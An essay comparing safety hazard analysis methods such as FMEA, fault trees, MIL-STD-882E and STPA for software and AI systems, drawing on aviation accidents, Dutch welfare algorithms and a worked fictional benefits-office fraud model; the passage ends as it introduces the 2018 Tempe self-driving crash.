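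The slides describe an airliner that landed in Warsaw in a crosswind. After landing, jets slow down using thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. To confirm that the plane was on the ground, the software checked for 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots. The plane touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway without turning fast enough. The reversers stayed shut, and the pilots could not override the software.

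The software met its designers' requirement, which they had good reason to set. In 1991 a reverser opened in flight on another airliner, which broke up, killing all 223 people aboard. The requirement kept the reversers shut in the air, but it did not make them available on every runway, which was also necessary.

Leveson draws on cases like this to claim that nearly all serious software accidents stem from flawed requirements, and few from coding errors. In a passage Dobbe quotes, she adds that the worst cases are those in which no one has a clear idea of the software's job, or of the actions it must avoid. She was writing in 2012 about the previous twenty years, so her evidence comes from conventional software. Robodebt fits her claim well, since its code averaged people's incomes exactly as the government wanted.

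The same thing can happen with a learned model, such as one used for predictive policing. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, but the police patrol the first three times as heavily and record 60 offences there and 20 in the second. A model trained on these records predicts 60 and 20. It passes a fairness test that compares its predictions with the records, because the two match in both districts. The police keep sending three quarters of their patrols to the first district, so the next month's records again show 60 offences there and 20 in the second.

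An FMEA of the software alone would find no failure here. Dobbe concludes that designers should draw the system's boundary widely enough to include both the policing that produces the data and the policing that uses the predictions. Dobbe argues from the mechanism and does not measure how much harm it does in any particular city, but the mechanism requires only uneven patrols and a test that uses the patrols' own records.

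### Should anyone multiply likelihood by severity?

The US auditors at GAO faulted 17 assessments for not estimating how likely each harm was. Such estimates help an agency decide which systems to examine. An agency with 200 AI systems and enough staff to examine ten can't choose by severity alone if a failure in any of them could leave someone without an income. One system might do this to 49 people a year and another to one person in a decade. Probability also makes it possible to compare a machine with what it replaces. *Safety* suggests that people might accept a delivery robot that causes accidents, provided these are rare and much less frequent than those of human operators. Showing that a robot meets this condition requires counting the accidents of both.

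Leveson thinks failure probabilities mislead when software is involved, for reasons given in MIT OpenCourseWare slides that draw on her books. A bearing wears out at random, but software given the same input does the same thing every time. People aren't random either, because they adapt to what happens around them. New designs have no history from which to estimate a failure rate. Analysts also tend to leave out whatever they have no figures for, such as management pressure or a mistaken operator, and the result still looks complete.

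In an example adapted from the slides, an analyst wrongly counts three starting distances between two planes as independent barriers against a mid-air collision: more than ten nautical miles, more than five, and more than one. Each barrier holds 99% of the time. If they were independent, all three would fail only once in a million cases. But planes within one mile of each other are also within five and ten, so all three fail once in a hundred cases.

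Boeing's forecast for the batteries of its 787 airliner was also far too optimistic. The company predicted no battery fire within 10 million flight hours. Two such events happened in the first 52,000 hours, or one every 26,000, nearly 400 times the rate that the forecast allowed.

Even if a model treats the same claim identically every time, different claims arrive each week, so "it wrongly flags 5% of honest claims" is a meaningful probability. It holds only while the claims resemble those in the test. It is also an average, so it can be badly wrong for a particular group. *Planning for Mistakes* describes an obstacle detector for trains that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses people in wheelchairs.

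The auditors have the better argument about systems already in use, because an office can count the payments that were wrongly stopped and break the count down by group. But an office has to decide whether to use a new system before it has anything to count, and Leveson has the stronger argument about forecasts made at that stage, especially when an analyst multiplies several guesses together.

### The American military's alternative

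The military standard *MIL-STD-882E* accepts much of Leveson's objection. For hardware, it combines severity with probability in the usual way. But it says that the probability of software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be found from historical data, so for software it replaces probability with how much control the software has.

There are five levels of control. At the first, the software acts on its own and nobody can step in to prevent an accident. At the second, independent safeguards have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays. At the third, a person or another controller has to complete the command, and there are several independent safeguards. The fourth covers software that only informs decisions, and the fifth covers software with no effect on safety.

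Severity and control together determine how thoroughly the developers must check the software. If the software could kill someone and belongs to either of the first two levels of control, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. For less dangerous combinations, testing may be enough. This classification sets how much work the developers must do before anyone can assess the risk, and the standard stresses that it is not itself a risk assessment.

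If a programme skips the work on its most critical software, it must record the risk as high, and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. This gives the programme an incentive to do the work. The organisations in the Dutch audit had the opposite incentive, because they could rate their own systems as "minimal risk".

The benefits office's software would belong to the first level, because the payment stops automatically and no independent safeguard catches mistakes. The severity scale suits the office less well, because the result depends on which consequences the analyst counts. It is based on deaths, injuries, environmental damage and financial loss, and any loss under $100,000 is "negligible", so one stopped benefit would require only some safety testing. If the 49 benefits are worth $12,000 each, the year's total of $588,000 is "marginal",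 which adds an analysis of the requirements and architecture. If the analyst also considers that somebody who loses an income might die by suicide, the severity is "catastrophic" and the strictest checks apply.

Assigning a level of control also requires a judgement about people. Software is on a lower level when an official reviews every flag than when a flag triggers an automatic stop, but only if the official really reviews them. The standard replaces an estimate of how often software fails with an estimate of how well somebody will intervene, which can be just as hard to get right.

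### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. A reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement, counter it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

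Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate a fault that would cause the movement. On a real flight, a faulty sensor would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced only one problem and did not have to work out which of several had come first.

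In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered it and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after its two sensors differed by 59 degrees, killing 157. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The NTSB found that even that crew did not react as Boeing had assumed.

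The rating determined how much protection the design needed. "Major" described severity, but the rating also depended on an unstated probability, because Boeing had in effect assumed a 100% chance that the pilots would respond correctly. A fault tree would have had the same flaw if its analyst had left out the branch for a confused crew. The benefits office makes a similar assumption when it treats 14 days without a reply as an answer.

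Critics of probability can point out that nobody had a sound figure for how likely the pilots were to respond correctly. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry reported that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design. Defenders can reply that almost any figure below 100% would have led to a safer aircraft. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a crew might face, and that the FAA develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots. It did not ask the FAA to abandon the use of probability.

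Boeing planned to redesign MCAS so that it would read both sensors, stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and normally act only once (Shepardson, 2019). The 5.5-degree limit would have kept MCAS off on both of the flights that crashed. The redesign did not depend on a better estimate of how pilots would respond.

### A repaired version of probability

Wisakanto and colleagues offer the most developed reply to Leveson's objection in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They adapt a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries to general-purpose AI. Assessors trace how a system's capabilities could lead to harm in society, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

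This approach addresses part of the criticism. A band such as "between one in a hundred and one in a thousand" implies less precision than a single figure, and tracing paths through society includes the people and institutions that a component analysis omits. If two assessors disagree, the record shows whether they differ about the facts or about an assumption.

The 737 MAX suggests, however, that writing an assumption down helps only if somebody then tests it under realistic conditions. Boeing's assumptions about pilots matched the published guidance of the FAA, which also approved the assessment that used them. Broad bands also don't supply the missing history of a new system. An office that puts a new agent in the band "unlikely" may still be guessing, although a reader can at least see that it is.

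### Harm without a fault

Carmakers have extended the older tradition to cover hazards that arise even when no part has failed. McDermid and colleagues explain that safety engineers used to assume that a system working as intended was safe. Engineers could no longer assume this once cars had driver assistance, because a camera in perfect condition can still mistake a white lorry for the sky. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended function, therefore covers hazards that arise from a function's limits, gaps in its specification and foreseeable misuse.

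The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should change the design to handle the hazardous situations they know about and search for others, for example by driving many kilometres in varied conditions. In the benefits office, a flagged claimant in hospital would be a known hazardous situation. This approach draws attention to the 14-day rule because it examines the intended function itself. But ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, and public offices do not have to use anything like it.

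Other engineers have extended FMEA from the finished model to the process of building it. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) treats each step in developing a model as a stage in a manufacturing process that can go wrong. Torc's *Introducing The ML FMEA*, a page by a developer of self-driving lorries, notes that ISO 21448 already calls for an analysis of how a model is trained, and that another technical report recommends FMEA for this purpose but gives little guidance. For the fraud score, the analysis would have a row for "collect past inspections", and "inspectors mostly visited the south" would be an obvious entry. It would catch the skewed data before anyone trained the model, but it would miss the deadline, which isn't part of the model's development.

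Machine learning also weakens assumptions behind all these methods. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observes that training examples take the place of a learned component's specification but can never cover every possible input. This makes it harder to say what counts as a failure, which an FMEA needs first. It also blurs Leveson's distinction between a wrong requirement and a coding error. If a model learned from skewed inspections, the data are both the requirement and the material the software was built from.

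Rare cases are a second difficulty. Training usually minimises the average error, so a model can become more accurate on common cases while becoming less accurate on unusual ones. Suppose 9,700 of the office's honest claimants have regular jobs and 100 have several small ones. A model that wrongly flags 4.5% of the first group and 53% of the second still wrongly flags only about 5% overall. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their statistical assumptions give little weight to rare events.

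They recommend that developers list situations in advance, set an accuracy target for each, and collect enough data to meet it. A separate team should write its own requirements and gather its own test data. If the two teams produce similar requirements, neither is likely to have overlooked much. Each component should also report how uncertain it is and raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything it has learned from.

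Developers can test the alarm only with novelties they have thought of, so they have to assume that future ones will be similar. The National Academies say that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use. If a new kind of work appears next year, such as app work paid by the minute, the alarm may not flag claims from those workers as new. The model would then score them with the same confidence as any other claim.

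## Looking for lost control with STPA

The benefits office knows what it will do with its model's scores, even though it can't know how the model will score claims from a new kind of worker. An analyst who uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with what the office will do, and looks for instructions and decisions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not any part has failed. Leveson has been developing the method since 2004. Engineers have applied it mostly to aircraft, cars and other machines, though Enbergs and colleagues used it to analyse the Dutch childcare scandal.

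### Accidents as lost control

Every method of hazard analysis is based on some idea of how accidents happen. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, FMEA and fault trees are based on the idea that accidents result from a chain of events. For example, a bearing wears out, which stops the motor and leaves the load hanging in the air. An engineer using these methods therefore looks for the part that will fail.

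Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats an accident as a loss of control, in which nobody enforced a constraint that would have kept the system safe. A broken part can cause this, and so can a report that never reaches the person who needs it.

Control works as a loop. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a machine, gives instructions to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its instructions using some rule and a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. A pilot's process model is a mental image of where the plane is and what it is doing, while a software controller's may be a few stored values.

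Leveson takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby four conditions that a controller has to meet:

- **A goal:** it must have a constraint to uphold.
- **The power to act:** it must be able to change what the process does.
- **The ability to observe:** it must be able to find out what state the process is in.
- **A model of the process:** it must have a sufficiently accurate picture of that state and of how its actions would change it.

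In the Warsaw landing, the software had a sound goal and could keep the thrust reversers shut, but its limited observations gave it a wrong model, in which the plane was still flying. The pilots had the right model but could not open the reversers. No component had failed, but neither controller met all four conditions.

Offices can fail the same test. The Dutch debt collectors who misread the tick box had a wrong model of the people they dealt with. San Francisco's officials had little power over the stalled taxis and could not observe how long they had blocked traffic.

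### The four steps in the benefits office

In the first step, the analyst and the stakeholders list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the fictional benefits office, two of each are enough to show the method:

- **Loss 1:** Somebody who is entitled to a benefit loses it.
- **Loss 2:** Public money goes to somebody who is not entitled to it.
- **Hazard 1:** An honest claimant's payment is set to stop although nobody has established fraud. This can lead to loss 1.
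- **Hazard 2:** The office keeps paying a claim that shows signs of fraud, and nobody is examining it. This can lead to loss 2.

Inverting the hazards gives two constraints. The office must not set a payment to stop until someone has established fraud, and it must not leave a suspicious claim unexamined.

The second step is to draw the control structure, usually as a diagram with the most powerful body at the top. A table can hold the same information.

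| Controller | What it directs | Instructions going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The ministry | Benefit law | A yearly report on spending and fraud |
| The ministry | The municipality | Regulations and funding | Benefits paid and fraud cases found |
| The municipality | The head of the office | Budget and targets | Costs and caseload |
| The head of the office | Officials and software | The 14-day rule and the threshold for a flag | Numbers of flags and stopped payments |
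| Officials and software | The claimant's payment | Letters, stops and restarts | Replies, returned letters and complaints |

The last column shows that every layer receives information about money and fraud, but nobody above the officials learns how many people lost a benefit they were entitled to. In the head's figures, the 49 wrongly stopped payments look like successes, because a stopped payment counts the same whether the claimant was a fraudster or a hospital patient.

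In the third step, the analyst checks whether each instruction could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. An instruction that could is called an unsafe control action.

| What is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the instruction | An official doesn't halt the countdown when the letter comes back undelivered | 1 |
| Giving it | The software stops a payment after 14 days without a reply, although nobody has established fraud | 1 |
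| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | An official cancels the stop on the sixteenth day, although the claimant's reply came on the tenth | 1 |
| Ending it too soon or keeping it up too long | An official pauses a check while a claimant is in hospital, and leaves the pause in place for a year after the claimant goes home | 2 |

A complete entry names the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the hazard. The context largely determines whether an action is unsafe. Stopping a payment is safe when an official has established fraud, but unsafe when the only ground is the lack of a reply. The 14-day rule had no row in the FMEA table but has one here, because the analyst asks when an instruction is dangerous, whether or not it departs from the plan.

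The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. In the case of the returned letter, the post room scans undelivered mail once a week and stores it in an archive, but the official's screen shows only that the letter went out and that no reply has come. The official concludes that the claimant read the letter and ignored it, and lets the countdown run. The claimant, who has moved house, finds out when the rent payment bounces. The official had the right goal and the power to halt the countdown, but could not observe the returned letter and so had a wrong model of the claimant.

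The scenario suggests the constraint that the countdown must not start until the office has confirmed that the letter arrived. The analyst then has to check this constraint against the other hazard. A fraudster could give a false address, never receive a letter and go on collecting, so the constraint must also require an official to examine the claim if the office can't confirm delivery within, say, four weeks.

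This would cut the wrongly stopped payments from 49 a year to about 31, based on the fault tree's figures for stray letters and illness. The remaining people receive their letters but can't deal with them. Their situation needs its own scenario and constraint, unless the office abandons the 14-day rule.

### Mapping a real welfare tool

Caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use software called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare. It applies rules translated from the benefit law and does not learn from data. The municipality describes Avola in a public register of algorithms, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) investigated what that description left out.

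Eight people took part: four municipal employees, two researchers from municipal ombudsman offices, which mediate between citizens and the municipality, and two members of civil society organisations. Two of the employees only gave interviews. The other six participants each received a large printed map of the system, based mainly on the register, and 11 questions to guide them. They spent 40 minutes correcting the map on their own and another 40 discussing it with others. The study's researchers then merged the six maps into one control structure and carried out the STPA themselves.

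The additions depended on who made them. Municipal staff added politicians, such as the aldermen who commission both Avola and the register. The civil society members added ways to complain, through the courts or the data protection authority, and asked whether the municipality's impact assessments still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman staff added least. One of them observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

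The researchers built four connected scenarios from this. A citizen's records are out of date, so Avola wrongly recommends a refusal. The caseworker accepts it, perhaps because software that applies the law seems unlikely to be wrong, or because there is no time to justify disagreeing in writing. The citizen's complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the file. Nobody adds up the complaints, so nobody notices that others have the same problem, and the developer never corrects it. An ombudsman who asks how the municipality tested Avola learns that it ran "legal tests", but not what they were. A civil society group that wants to sue can't get figures on errors because none exist.

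That last detail is real. The researchers obtained the municipality's internal assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. To the question of how it measures errors, the municipality answered that they do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". In control terms, the municipality cannot observe whether its tool works.

The scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. They say that the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. This is surely true, but it is a weak comparison, because the register is a public web page and they also had interviews, workshops and a confidential document. An experienced auditor with the same access might have spotted the missing error figures without STPA. The clearest gain came from the choice of participants. A member of the ombudsman staff raised the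 problem of outdated records, and a civil society member pointed out that the register couldn't show the conditions under which caseworkers decide.

### Systems that learn

Because Avola follows fixed rules, it can't show whether STPA works for machine learning. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the method to three kinds of system that do learn. One warns doctors in the Netherlands that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Another, under development in Canada, adjusts diabetic patients' insulin doses without a person in the loop. The third turns text into images, which artists use for storyboards. Rismani carried out all three analyses and drew nine control diagrams. The preceding meetings with developers ranged from a single meeting to monthly meetings for eight months.

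STPA's steps could be applied to AI, but several had to be interpreted more broadly. The list of losses grew to include privacy, creativity and a patient's comfort as well as death and injury. The boundaries went around activities, such as collecting data or using the finished system. Drawing a boundary around the model alone was of little use, because developers can choose the data and the design but can't directly control what the model learns.

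It also proved hard to say who controls whom. The sepsis warning is one piece of feedback among others if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctor. An audit of the model's accuracy would give the same result in either case, although a false alarm is more dangerous when doctors must act on it. Similarly, the fraud score in the benefits office moves up the control structure when the head tells officials to stop questioning it.

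The analyses also revealed a type of scenario that Rismani and colleagues consider specific to AI. Developers retrain or update a model, or people start using it for something else, but the safeguards still fit the old version or use. Engineers who apply STPA to a machine with fixed abilities don't usually look for this.

The study shows that a trained analyst can apply STPA to learning systems and get sensible results. Rismani checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, but nobody analysed the same three systems by another method, so we don't know what a method that takes less work would have found. None of the systems was an AI agent, although the security agencies recommended STPA with agents in mind in their joint guidance.

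Whether AI developers would want to use the method is a separate question. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), the lead author interviewed 30 people, at six companies, whose work includes assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. She explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each, and then discussed each method for ten minutes.

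Most of the 30 liked both FMEA and STPA, mainly because their existing practice had so little structure. They thought FMEA did too little to account for how people use a system. They liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses, but some doubted that arrows for control and feedback could adequately represent social relations. Several found it hard to decide where the system should end. A product manager said that both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new type of person. Others wanted proof that STPA works before they invested in it, and expected it to take more training than FMEA, which resembled things they already did.

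These were first impressions from people who had never tried STPA, and there was too little time to discuss loss scenarios properly. The study also excluded government staff. It shows that the method appeals to practitioners and that they expect trouble introducing it, but it can't show whether they would have found more hazards with it.

### Does STPA find more than its rivals?

STPA's developers say it finds hazards that older methods miss, and have published comparisons to support this. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) summarises several. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA identified every cause of loss in the official fault trees, and others in the software and the overall design. For a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, it produced 19 safety requirements missing from two official analyses. But the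 paper points out that the people who compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had invented STPA or helped to develop it. Such people are likely to apply it unusually well, and they had the older analysis to improve on.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a fairer comparison with 21 students in Stuttgart, most of whom knew little about safety analysis. Working in three groups of seven, the students wrote down what the software must do to be safe in three systems: the doors of a train, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning. Each group used STPA on one system, FMEA on another and fault trees on the third, after two hours of training per method.

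| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA therefore yielded about a third more requirements than FMEA and took about a quarter longer. The advantage is real but modest, and much of it may reflect the extra time. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they show which method produced the longest lists, not the proportion of real dangers each method found. Each group also submitted one joint list per task, so the comparison rests on nine lists, three for each method.

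Sulaman and colleagues got a different result when they compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman had already analysed the system in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* and found 14 inadequate commands. A second analyst with experience of safety-critical systems then did an FMEA from the same documents, without looking at the earlier findings. The two methods gave similar results and took about the same time, though nobody measured the time exactly.

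One reason may be that this FMEA was modern and considered software defects, communication errors between components, and an attacker who poses as a sensor. Leveson's criticism of FMEA applies best to an analyst who only asks which part will break, and a good FMEA analyst asks more than that. But the comparison covers one car system with one analyst per method, so a difference between the analysts could easily hide a difference between the methods, or the reverse.

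Two further comparisons favour STPA. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, 2018) finds that STPA with a security extension could take longer than a variant of FMEA but help analysts find more hazards. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, in which engineers ask how each function of a system could fail.

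The most recent case is a two-armed robot that supports patients who can't hold the position themselves during a breast X-ray. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used STPA together with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems. The analyses led them to tighten all 19 of their initial requirements and add eight more. They credit 13 of the 27 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both.

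Requirements credited only to SHARD include preventing anyone from bypassing a request to stop and making the robot wait for the patient to settle after a change of posture. Those credited only to STPA mostly concern what people know and tell each other. For example, the robot must show when its reading of the patient's posture is provisional, and the radiographer must check on the patient's wellbeing before each exposure.

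The team applied SHARD to the whole procedure, but limited STPA to mistakes by the radiographer and the patient so as not to repeat the technical faults. The 13 to 7 result therefore doesn't show that STPA is the weaker method, since what each method "missed" was largely what the team had assigned to the other. For the same reason, the study can't support its suggestion that either method alone would probably have overlooked many of the hazards.

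The questions are also similar. SHARD's guide words are "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value", and the first four closely match STPA's questions about an instruction that someone withholds, gives or gives at the wrong time. In the benefits office, a HAZOP team that examined the letter using the guide word "no" would probably have found the undelivered mail as well. STPA differs in two other ways. The analyst can call an instruction unsafe even when it is exactly what the designers intended, and has to draw the layers above the office, where the missing feedback came to light.

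Together, the comparisons suggest that STPA tends to produce somewhat longer lists than FMEA or fault trees, especially about software and people, and that a skilled analyst can narrow the gap. The studies all covered machines, and none compared the methods on an office that decides about people's rights, where STPA's extra layers ought to matter most. They also counted hazards or requirements without following the systems to see which of the listed dangers occurred.

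### Cost, ranking and judgement

The most common complaint about STPA is the effort it takes. Suppose the analyst finds 20 instructions in the benefits office and asks four questions about each, which makes 80 questions. If half of them reveal an unsafe action and each unsafe action has three plausible causes, the office has 120 scenarios to deal with.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that STPA costs less than it appears to. Analysts can start with one loss, leave the others for later, and reuse much of the control structure for the next system. Two Google engineers who tried STPA part-time for five months found defects in the company's services, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also thinks that spending on the analysis should be proportionate to the potential harm, and that companies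 can learn the method from courses or hire experts.

These arguments come from an advocate and are addressed to companies that build the most advanced AI models. The Google result is encouraging, but it concerns the reliability of services and relies on hindsight. A municipality is in a weaker position than these companies. The one that uses Avola lacked the expertise or resources to answer a question about error rates properly, according to an interview with one of its staff. Reusing others' work would help it more than training would. The layers from parliament down to the municipality are much the same for every benefit, so a ministry could draw them once for all municipalities.

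STPA also doesn't rank the 120 scenarios, because it doesn't estimate their likelihood. Mylius recommends choosing the most serious losses first and pursuing only the unsafe actions that lead to them. This shortens the list, but doesn't help to choose between scenarios that lead to the same loss. In the benefits office, undelivered letters and illness both lead to people losing their income, and the fault tree's percentages were needed to show that illness affects more of them. Mylius answers the related criticism that STPA is subjective by saying that expert judgement may be the best guide where data are scarce. This is a good reason to rely on judgement for a new kind of AI model, but a poor one for the benefits office, which could collect data by counting its returned letters.

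But rankings have their own problems. In the FMEA of the braking system, the attacker posing as a sensor got the highest severity score but only 15 points out of 125 overall, because the attack seemed very unlikely. An office could sensibly use STPA to find its scenarios and then, where it has records, count how often each occurs.

Results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues concede this in the 2024 study and note that analysts are free to include social factors or leave them out. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists.

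Even experienced users apply the terms differently. In the Avola analysis, de Troya and colleagues list "opaque decision logic" as a hazard. Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, it is a possible cause, like a biased dataset. The hazard would be a state such as an eligible person being on course for a refusal.

FMEA and HAZOP depend on judgement just as much as STPA does. STPA at least links each constraint to a loss, so a reader can see where two analysts disagreed, but making that comparison requires a second analyst, which doubles the cost.

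### Who draws the boundary

De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to put on the map is partly political, because what becomes visible depends on who has a say. They invited ombudsmen and civil society groups because these know both the complaints and the law. No welfare claimants took part, so others spoke for them, although Dobbe wants the people at risk to be involved. The ombudsman staff doubted that a map of the system could convey a claimant's story at all.

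Rismani and colleagues have a partial answer. If an analysis has to begin with a list of losses, readers can see which ones are missing and object, whereas an office that never writes a list can ignore a loss without anybody noticing. This only works if outsiders can read the list. The register entry for Avola records that the municipality carried out two impact assessments, but doesn't include their findings.

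In the 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues warn that neither STPA nor FMEA can settle whether a technology is good for society. Either method might make software that guesses people's gender from their faces slightly safer, but it would not address the objection to using such software at all.

More ordinary choices have similar effects. Suppose the ministry, not the head of the benefits office, had set the 14-day rule. The head could then reasonably place the rule outside the boundary because the office can't change it. The analysis would still recommend delivery receipts, faster scanning of returned mail and a phone call to people who don't answer. These would help, but the office would continue to stop payments to people who had done nothing wrong.

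## Eliminating a hazard instead of guarding against it

If the benefits office abolished the 14-day rule, it could no longer stop a payment because somebody failed to answer a letter. Safety engineers use the word "elimination" only for changes like this, and they prefer it to every other remedy.

### What counts as elimination

An engineer has eliminated a hazard when the system can no longer get into the dangerous state. *MIL-STD-882E*, the American military's safety standard, describes its "Eliminated" level as incapable of occurring. The next level, "Improbable", generally means a chance of less than one in a million. No amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move a hazard from "Improbable" to "Eliminated". Even if the post lost only one letter in ten million, the 14-day rule would still be a hazard to whoever was waiting for that letter.

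One way to test whether a remedy eliminates a hazard is to assume that everyone and everything else fails. Suppose the model is wrong, the letter goes astray and the official isn't paying attention. If the payment can still stop because the claimant didn't reply, the office has not eliminated the hazard. It may have reduced the risk by making the loss rarer or less severe. It may also be able to detect the dangerous state, for instance with a weekly list of returned letters, or warn an official about it, but detection and warning protect the claimant only if somebody acts in time.

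Whether deleting an input eliminates the hazard also depends on which hazard the office has named. Deleting nationality from the model's inputs eliminates its direct use, which may be what the law requires. But honest foreigners could still face more checks than honest citizens, because the model may infer much the same information from other data.

### The order of preference

When elimination isn't feasible, the standard requires developers to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, and ranks the ways of doing so by effectiveness. The first of four steps in an earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, was "design for minimum risk". The 2012 edition lists eliminating a hazard and altering the design as separate steps, which makes it harder to claim that a somewhat safer design has eliminated the hazard.

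The standard was written for weapons and does not rank AI remedies, so the last column here is a matter of judgement.

| Step | In the benefits office | Common AI remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard through design | Silence can't stop a payment | Not using a score for the decision |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | The deadline is 60 days instead of 14 | Removing a variable, retraining, moving the threshold |
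| Add engineered features or devices | A returned letter halts the countdown automatically | Filters |
| Provide warnings | The official's screen shows that the letter came back | Explanations |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Officials have instructions to phone before a payment stops | Human review, staff instructions |

Retraining the model or raising its threshold changes how often it is wrong, and a higher threshold also lets more fraud through. A filter intervenes automatically, for example by blocking letters to people registered as hospital patients, but it catches only the cases somebody thought of. An explanation gives the official information, but the official still has to decide what to do with it.

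Human review is harder to place. A software lock that prevents any stop without an official's approval is an engineered feature, but it only guarantees that somebody clicks. Human review belongs at the bottom because the protection comes from that person's judgement, which depends on training, time and procedure.

Not using a score is the only entry in the last column that reaches the top step. Human review, explanations and staff instructions fall within the lowest two steps. Under the standard, developers should avoid relying on the bottom step alone for hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone.

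The ranking is only a guide. Automatic detection of returned letters ranks below a slightly longer deadline but might protect more people. Developers following the standard estimate what each measure would achieve, and an office can combine several.

### Three rules for the benefits office

To eliminate the hazard, a rule has to bar the office from stopping any payment until an official has established fraud from evidence other than the score. Then no one can lose an income by not answering the letter, whatever happens to it. A rule against stopping payments on a score alone would change nothing, because the office already stops them only when there is both a score and no reply.

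If reviewing each of the 670 flagged files takes three hours, the office needs about 2,000 hours of staff time a year, somewhat more than one full-time official works. If a benefit is worth $1,000 a month and 180 fraudsters receive it for an extra month and a half because of the review, the office pays out another $270,000, some of which it will never recover.

A second rule might make every decision to stop payment reversible. The hazard is that a claimant loses their income and nobody can restore it before the damage becomes permanent. Back pay a year later does not bring back a lost home, so the office would have to resume payment as soon as the claimant objects and settle the dispute afterwards. If all 180 fraudsters objected and each case took three months, this would cost up to $540,000. The rule also wouldn't help a hospital patient who can't object, so it would limit the damage but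 not replace the rule about evidence.

Keeping flagged cases out of the training data is meant to remove the feedback loop, in which a model learns from cases that its own scores selected. Applied literally, the rule would also remove almost all the fraud the model could learn from. Without the 670 flagged claims, the model would learn from the other 9,330, which include only 20 of the 200 fraudsters, and nobody has caught those 20.

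If the office picks claims at random, hides the model's scores from the officials who check them, and trains the model only on those claims, the model's past scores can't influence its later ones. A random claim that also has a flag can stay in the data, because the office didn't pick it for the flag. But 1,000 random checks a year would find about 20 fraudsters and put 980 honest people through a check. The office would need ten years to collect 200 examples of fraud, by which time the early ones would be out of date. An office that finds this impractical should probably not retrain its model on its own results.

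### The operator in Tempe

The rule about evidence still depends on whether officials establish fraud carefully or sign whatever the software flags. The death of a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 is the best-documented case of a company relying on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs it almost second by second.

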